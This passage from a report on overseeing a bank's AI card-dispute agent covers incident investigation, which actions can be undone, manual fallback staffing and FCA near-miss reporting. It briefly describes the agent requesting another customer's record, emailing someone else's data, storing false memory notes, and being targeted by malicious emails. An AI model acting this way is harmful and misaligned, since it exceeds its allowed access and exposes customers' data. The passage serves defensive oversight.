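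Staff should preserve the agent's memory, logs and configuration for the investigation. They then have to find the affected cases. If the failure started 20 days ago, there are 40,000 cases to search. If each record is linked to its case, an investigator can list every case that used the faulty version or read a particular document. Otherwise, somebody has to compare timestamps across several systems' logs and guess which entries belong together.

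What the bank can repair depends on the action:

| What the agent did | What the bank can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared a refund that is still on hold | Cancel it | The delay to genuine customers |
| Paid an invalid refund | Ask for the money back or charge it to the account, where the law and contract allow | Money a fraudster has already moved |
| Rejected a valid claim | Reopen the case and pay | Hardship while the customer waited |
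| Emailed somebody else's data | Tell the people affected, and the regulator where required | The disclosure |
| Saved a false note in its memory | Delete the note and recheck later decisions | Actions already taken because of the note |

The release team should fill in such a table and test the repairs before the agent goes live. An action with nothing useful in the middle column needs a stronger runtime limit. The card-dispute agent's email tool therefore needs stronger limits than its refund tool, even though the refund tool handles the money.

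Someone also has to do the agent's work after it is withdrawn. According to the change record shown earlier, staff could return to manual handling within 15 minutes. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to settle a dispute from scratch. The daily 2,000 cases would then take 333 hours of work, enough to occupy about 48 people for seven hours each. If the bank has kept only ten of those people and moved the rest to other jobs, the ten can settle 420 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 1,580 a day.

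The ten will also get slower at settling disputes if they only approve the agent's proposals. DIGIT lists the loss of workers' skills among the risks in the FSB's report. The bank could have each employee decide a few cases a week without the agent, which would also supply the independent decisions needed to test the agent. During an outage, the employees could take urgent cases first and let a restricted version of the agent sort the rest, provided the fault doesn't affect sorting.

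The bank needs some of these people even when the agent is working. In the deployment described by Guda and colleagues, about one in nine applicants couldn't use the automated process because it required a working phone number and an email address. The institution considered a separate route for them but decided it would cost too much.

### Incidents and near misses

A bank that withdraws an agent may also have to report why. The extended incident rules that the FCA confirmed in October 2026 will cover near misses as well as significant AI failures.

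A near miss occurs when the agent tries to do something dangerous and a limit or a person stops it. For example, the lookup tool might block a request for another customer's record, or a reviewer might notice an account number in a draft email. Near misses show that the controls worked in those cases, but also that the agent attempted the actions. The next attempt may take a form that the controls don't cover.

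Recording near misses can also help the bank spot patterns much sooner than waiting for complaints. If reviewers miss a quarter of the agent's wrong emails, they stop about three for every one that reaches a customer. Most near misses will be too minor to report to the FCA, but the bank should still log each one against the agent configuration that produced it and add the case to its release tests. If an attack caused the near miss, the bank should also tell the provider, because other firms using the same model may be receiving the same malicious email.
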